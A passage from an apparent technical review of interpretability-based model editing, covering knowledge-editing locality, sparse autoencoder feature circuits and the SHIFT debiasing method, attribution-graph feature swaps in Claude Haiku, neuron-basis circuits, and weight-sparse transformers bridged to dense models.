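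Choosing a layer where edits succeed more often doesn't necessarily reduce the damage. With ROME, the layers selected by Datta and colleagues' method left locality almost unchanged, at 0.96 and 0.29. Locality was only 0.63 and 0.19 with the layers selected by an older gradient method.

A high locality score can also hide damage close to the edited fact. In tests on Gemma 3, *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports ordinary locality of about 96 per cent, but only 17 to 20 per cent on a fine-grained version of the measure. The results differed little whether the editor always used the last three layers, chose layers by causal tracing or chose them separately for each input.

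Zhao and colleagues tested MCircKE on the general tests MMLU (school and professional subjects) and CommonsenseQA. Scores changed by 0.10 and 0.24 percentage points respectively, compared with 0.06 and 0.41 for ROME and 0.34 and 1.24 for an adapter on the full model. With LoFiT's offsets trained on TruthfulQA, a chat version of Llama 2 7B scored slightly higher than before on MMLU and on two sets of general-knowledge questions.

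For MCircKE, such small changes are only mildly reassuring. GPT-2 models score close to chance on MMLU, so an edit can hardly lower their scores. Neither test includes questions about subjects similar to the edited one, where the formula for ROME predicts the most interference and where the "Windows Server" error occurred.

The shared heads are likely to matter more when edits accumulate. Zhao and colleagues compared the circuits for 200 facts in GPT-2 Large and found that they overlapped much more than random sets of the same size. They suggest that an editor could save effort by starting from a stored circuit instead of searching again for every fact. The overlap also means that successive edits would retrain many of the same matrices. Zhao and colleagues tested only one edit at a time, and they leave open whether thousands of edits through the same heads would interfere with one another.

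## Intervening on finer units and on models trained to be sparse

Successive edits through the same heads may interfere because a head or an MLP block is a large unit that many tasks share. Researchers have tried to get around this overlap by intervening on smaller units of an existing model, such as single neurons or learned features. They have also trained new models with nearly all connections set to zero, hoping that different tasks would then use different parts.

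Li and Subramani's results give some reason to try smaller units, since removing neurons or features mostly hurt performance on the task they were found for. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, also worked with units smaller than a head, steering the emotional tone of text along directions inside heads. They got the intended emotion 69.8 per cent of the time, compared with 53.1 per cent for an instruction in the prompt.

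### Sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders, which Li and Subramani also used, are meant to separate features stored in superposition. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. Each one rewrites an activation vector $x$ as

$$x = \sum_i f_i\, v_i + b + \varepsilon$$

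Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is its strength on this input, $b$ is a constant vector and $\varepsilon$ is the error, which is whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Training penalises both the error and the total strength of the features, so only a small fraction of them are active at once. The equation is exact because it includes the error, so an experimenter can set one $f_i$ to zero and leave the rest of the vector unchanged.

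The errors made up 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in these vectors, but the model relies on them. When Marks and colleagues discarded the residual stream errors in a test of subject-verb agreement, they severely disrupted the model's choice of verb. An intervention on features can't change whatever information is in the errors.

Circuits made of features were much smaller than circuits made of neurons. Fewer than 100 feature and error nodes explained most of the model's preference for the right verb form, whereas it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. But the circuits that people can read in full leave out a lot. The researchers labelled an 86-node circuit by hand for sentences with a clause between the subject and the verb, and its faithfulness was only 0.21.

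### Removing gender from a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues then used features to repair a classifier that had learned the wrong thing. The classifier reads Pythia-70M's activations on a short biography and decides whether the person is a professor or a nurse. In its training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so nothing in the labels showed which difference it was supposed to learn. The repair, called SHIFT, has four steps:

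1. Find the features that contribute most to the classifier's accuracy on the training data. There were 67.
2. Look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and the words it promotes, and judge whether it has anything to do with the profession. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
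4. Optionally, train the classifier again on the same biased data.

The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The "gender" column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50 per cent means the classifier no longer tracks gender.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
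| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then trained again | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced labels from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Because the groups are equal in size, the first two columns also show where the gain came from. Removing the gender features lowered accuracy from 99 to 93 per cent on male professors and female nurses, who fit the training pattern, but raised it from 25 to 85 per cent on female professors and male nurses. Retraining the classifier raised these figures to 95 and 91 per cent, even though gender still predicted every label in the training data, presumably because the classifier had to learn from other information with the gender features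 switched off.

The researchers used no labels that separated gender from profession and did not have to know in advance that gender was the problem. But the method relied on features that a person could understand. They gave up on a version of SHIFT that used neurons because they could interpret almost none of the neurons.

This classifier only predicts professions, so removing 55 features could do little harm beyond making those predictions less accurate. But a language model that writes ordinary text needs to track whether someone is a man or a woman, and the same removal might cause pronoun errors.

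### Swapping Texas for California

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) applied a related method to a much larger model. They trained a cross-layer transcoder to approximate the outputs of the model's MLP blocks. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one.

To study a single prompt, they substitute the transcoder for the MLP blocks and add error terms so that the output matches the real model's exactly. They also hold the attention patterns and the normalisation at their values from the real run. The input to any feature $t$ is then a plain sum over earlier nodes:

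$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier node and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its link to $t$ on this prompt. The researchers draw each term as an edge to form an attribution graph, then prune the graph to its most influential nodes.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) drew these graphs for Claude Haiku 3.5 in a companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, using a transcoder with 30 million features. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Together with features that promote naming a capital, these raise the score of "Austin".

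If the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, then changing the state should change the capital. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features found on a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, though some needed a stronger injection. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

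These are demonstrations on chosen prompts, and Lindsey and colleagues give no success rate for the swap, though they do give one for poems. Before writing the second line of a couplet, the model sometimes activates features for a word that could end that line, such as "rabbit". The researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70 per cent of cases.

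Some swaps worked only at unnatural strength. To make the model give a synonym of "small" instead of its opposite, the researchers had to inject the synonym features at about four times their normal activation, and they used six times in the main experiment. The function vectors that Shih and colleagues tested also worked only at unnatural strength. In the Dallas example, the graph shows a direct link from Dallas to Austin that bypasses Texas, so an intervention on Texas has to overcome the effect of a link it doesn't change.

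### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One reason the share was not higher is that the transcoder is an imperfect copy, with a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent on Haiku. On prompts where a smaller 18-layer model predicted the next token correctly but with fairly low confidence, the best transcoder, run without error terms, predicted the same token only half the time. Adding the error terms makes the outputs match, but nobody can interpret those terms.

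The graphs also hold the attention patterns fixed, so they show what information a head moved but not why it attended where it did. The IOI circuit's inhibition heads work by changing where the name movers attend, so such a graph would miss their main effect. Lindsey and colleagues ran into this problem with antonyms, where an important step from "opposite" to "large" seemed to work through attention and did not appear in the graph.

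Another limit is that each graph describes only one prompt. In a joint review introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, researchers from several laboratories call the graphs "execution traces" rather than general algorithms. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. The researchers reproduced many of the original findings on small open models, but report that error terms often make up so much of a graph that they block the search for a circuit.

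### Steering with ordinary neurons

Training a transcoder with millions of features takes a lot of compute and may not always be necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to neurons. Earlier studies used the coordinates of an MLP block's output as "neurons", but the block's second weight matrix has already mixed the real neurons' activations together at that point. This spreads each neuron's contribution over many coordinates, so a circuit needs many of them.

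In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made from the activations before the mixing were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from the outputs. Switching to RelP, one of the two scoring methods that Li and Subramani used, closed most of the remaining gap with autoencoder features. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness on subject-verb agreement. Ablating those neurons removed nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, so later components evidently did not make up for the loss, at least on these simple sentence templates.

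This weakens the comparison in which Marks and colleagues removed 55 neurons, because they counted output coordinates as neurons. It does not address their other objection, that people could not tell what the neurons meant. Arora and colleagues relied on descriptions that a language model wrote for each neuron.

They also repeated the Dallas experiment. Automatic tracing found 257 influential neurons. The researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". They steered each group by multiplying its activations by a constant between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and the changes fitted the labels. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. The researchers chose the constant separately for each group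 on this one prompt, so the result shows that steering these neurons can change the answer, but not how reliably a fixed constant would work.

A more informative test used 50 questions about state capitals. The researchers multiplied the activation of the most influential neuron in the "say a capital" group by factors from 0 to 2. On most questions, rescaling this neuron could change the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". That is a large effect for one of roughly 459,000 neurons. However, the questions all have the same form, and the experiment does not show what else the neuron does.

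Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The number of connections is a bigger problem, because when they selected edges as well as neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80 per cent faithfulness on verb agreement.

### Training with almost all the weights at zero

Another option is to train a model whose circuits are less likely to become tangled than those in ordinary models. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small transformers trained on Python code. After every training update, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually kept fewer entries, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in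 1,000 is nonzero.

Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels (single coordinates) of the residual stream. Spreading a concept over many channels would use up scarce connections, so training favours compact representations.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that let the model reach a loss of 0.15 (a probability of about 86 per cent for the right continuation) with all other nodes fixed at their average values. A node is a single neuron, attention channel, or point where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream, and an edge is a single nonzero weight.

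Circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit's few nodes while leaving the rest of the network intact severely impaired the model's performance on the task, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine edges:

1. In the first MLP block, one neuron detects any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
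2. At the end of the string, a head in layer 10 uses the first signal to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second signal, which selects the matching closing mark.

A circuit this small can support exact predictions about new inputs. In another task, the model must close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested inside another. An attention head measures nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for two brackets. In a made-up example with a threshold of 0.1, two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, which is high enough, but the same two among 40 tokens give 0.05, so the model wrongly treats the longer list as flat.

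Gao and colleagues found this failure in the full sparse model when they made nested lists very long. They also caused the opposite error by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before a flat list. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability.

Other parts of these models are less clear. The simplified account of bracket counting leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, and on harder tasks the researchers still found concepts spread across nodes that also had other functions. They chose the three circuits they examined in detail because these looked simple.

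### The cost of sparsity, and bridges to ordinary models

For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant gives smaller circuits and better predictions. But Gao and colleagues have not yet been able to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. The researchers expect such models will never match the ability of frontier models.

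They therefore tried to use a sparse model to control a dense one. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense model. A "bridge" before each attention and MLP block translates activations between the two. During part of the training, they ran hybrid models, with early layers from one model and later layers from the other, and penalised any difference from the dense model's predictions. This forces the two models to represent similar information at the same depth.

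To steer the dense model, the researchers choose a meaningful channel in the sparse model and work out how its activation $a$ would change if the text were different. The bridge turns this into a change in the dense model's activations:

$$\Delta x_{\text{dense}} = s\,(a_{\text{other}} - a)\, r$$

Here $r$ is the bridge's direction for that channel, scaled to suit the dense model, and $s$ is a strength between 0 and 1. In one test, the researchers changed the channel for the type of quotation mark in a double-quoted string, and the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. In the other, they changed a channel that distinguishes lines such as "while True", which should end in a colon, from lines such as "return True", which should not. The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary, and the tests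 cover one small model and two hand-picked channels.

A later paper, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can each be explained on their own, far more than in Pythia-70M, the dense model used for comparison. Knowing what a weight does across all text would help an editor predict the side effects of changing it, which can't be predicted from a circuit found on one task. Bushnaq and colleagues' method has a similar aim, but it splits ordinary weight matrices into simple pieces and so does not require training a sparse model.

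### How the two approaches do on the four tests

Both approaches can change an output as intended, but the evidence that the change happens through the predicted pathway is stronger for sparse models. In a sparse model, researchers can list every weight in the string-closing circuit and show that the circuit still works when the rest of the network is held at average values. An attribution graph describes a substitute for the model, so researchers need to check it against the original. Ameisen and colleagues found that the graph's estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of ablation. However, some agreement between graphs and interventions is automatic, because researchers hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects on features before that layer match the graph. For this reason, Lindsey and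 colleagues put more weight on changes in the model's answer.

Specificity is less certain for both. No measurement of damage to unrelated tasks is reported for the Texas swap or the rescaled neuron. One of the Texas features responds mainly to law and government in the state, which is irrelevant to naming a capital, but suppressing the feature could matter in a legal document. Circuits in sparse models also share parts. The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Deleting those four parts would also cut the other 32 connections, whereas setting only the nine weights to zero might do less damage elsewhere.

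The approaches differ most on new inputs. Features and neurons that matter on one prompt often don't matter on the next, even when the task is the same. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and grouped 27 features as multilingual. Twenty of them were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three pruned graphs. Editing at this level is more precise, but without a stable list of targets, an editor may have to retrace the circuit for each new kind of prompt. SHIFT partly avoids this by adding up each feature's effects over many biographies before anyone judges the feature.

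A sparse model offers one circuit for a whole task but requires too much computation for most uses. Gao and colleagues suggest reducing the computation by training a bridged sparse model on a narrow but important set of texts, such as those involving refusal or deception. Its circuits would describe the dense model only on text of that kind, and researchers would still have to check whether an intervention based on them works on other text.
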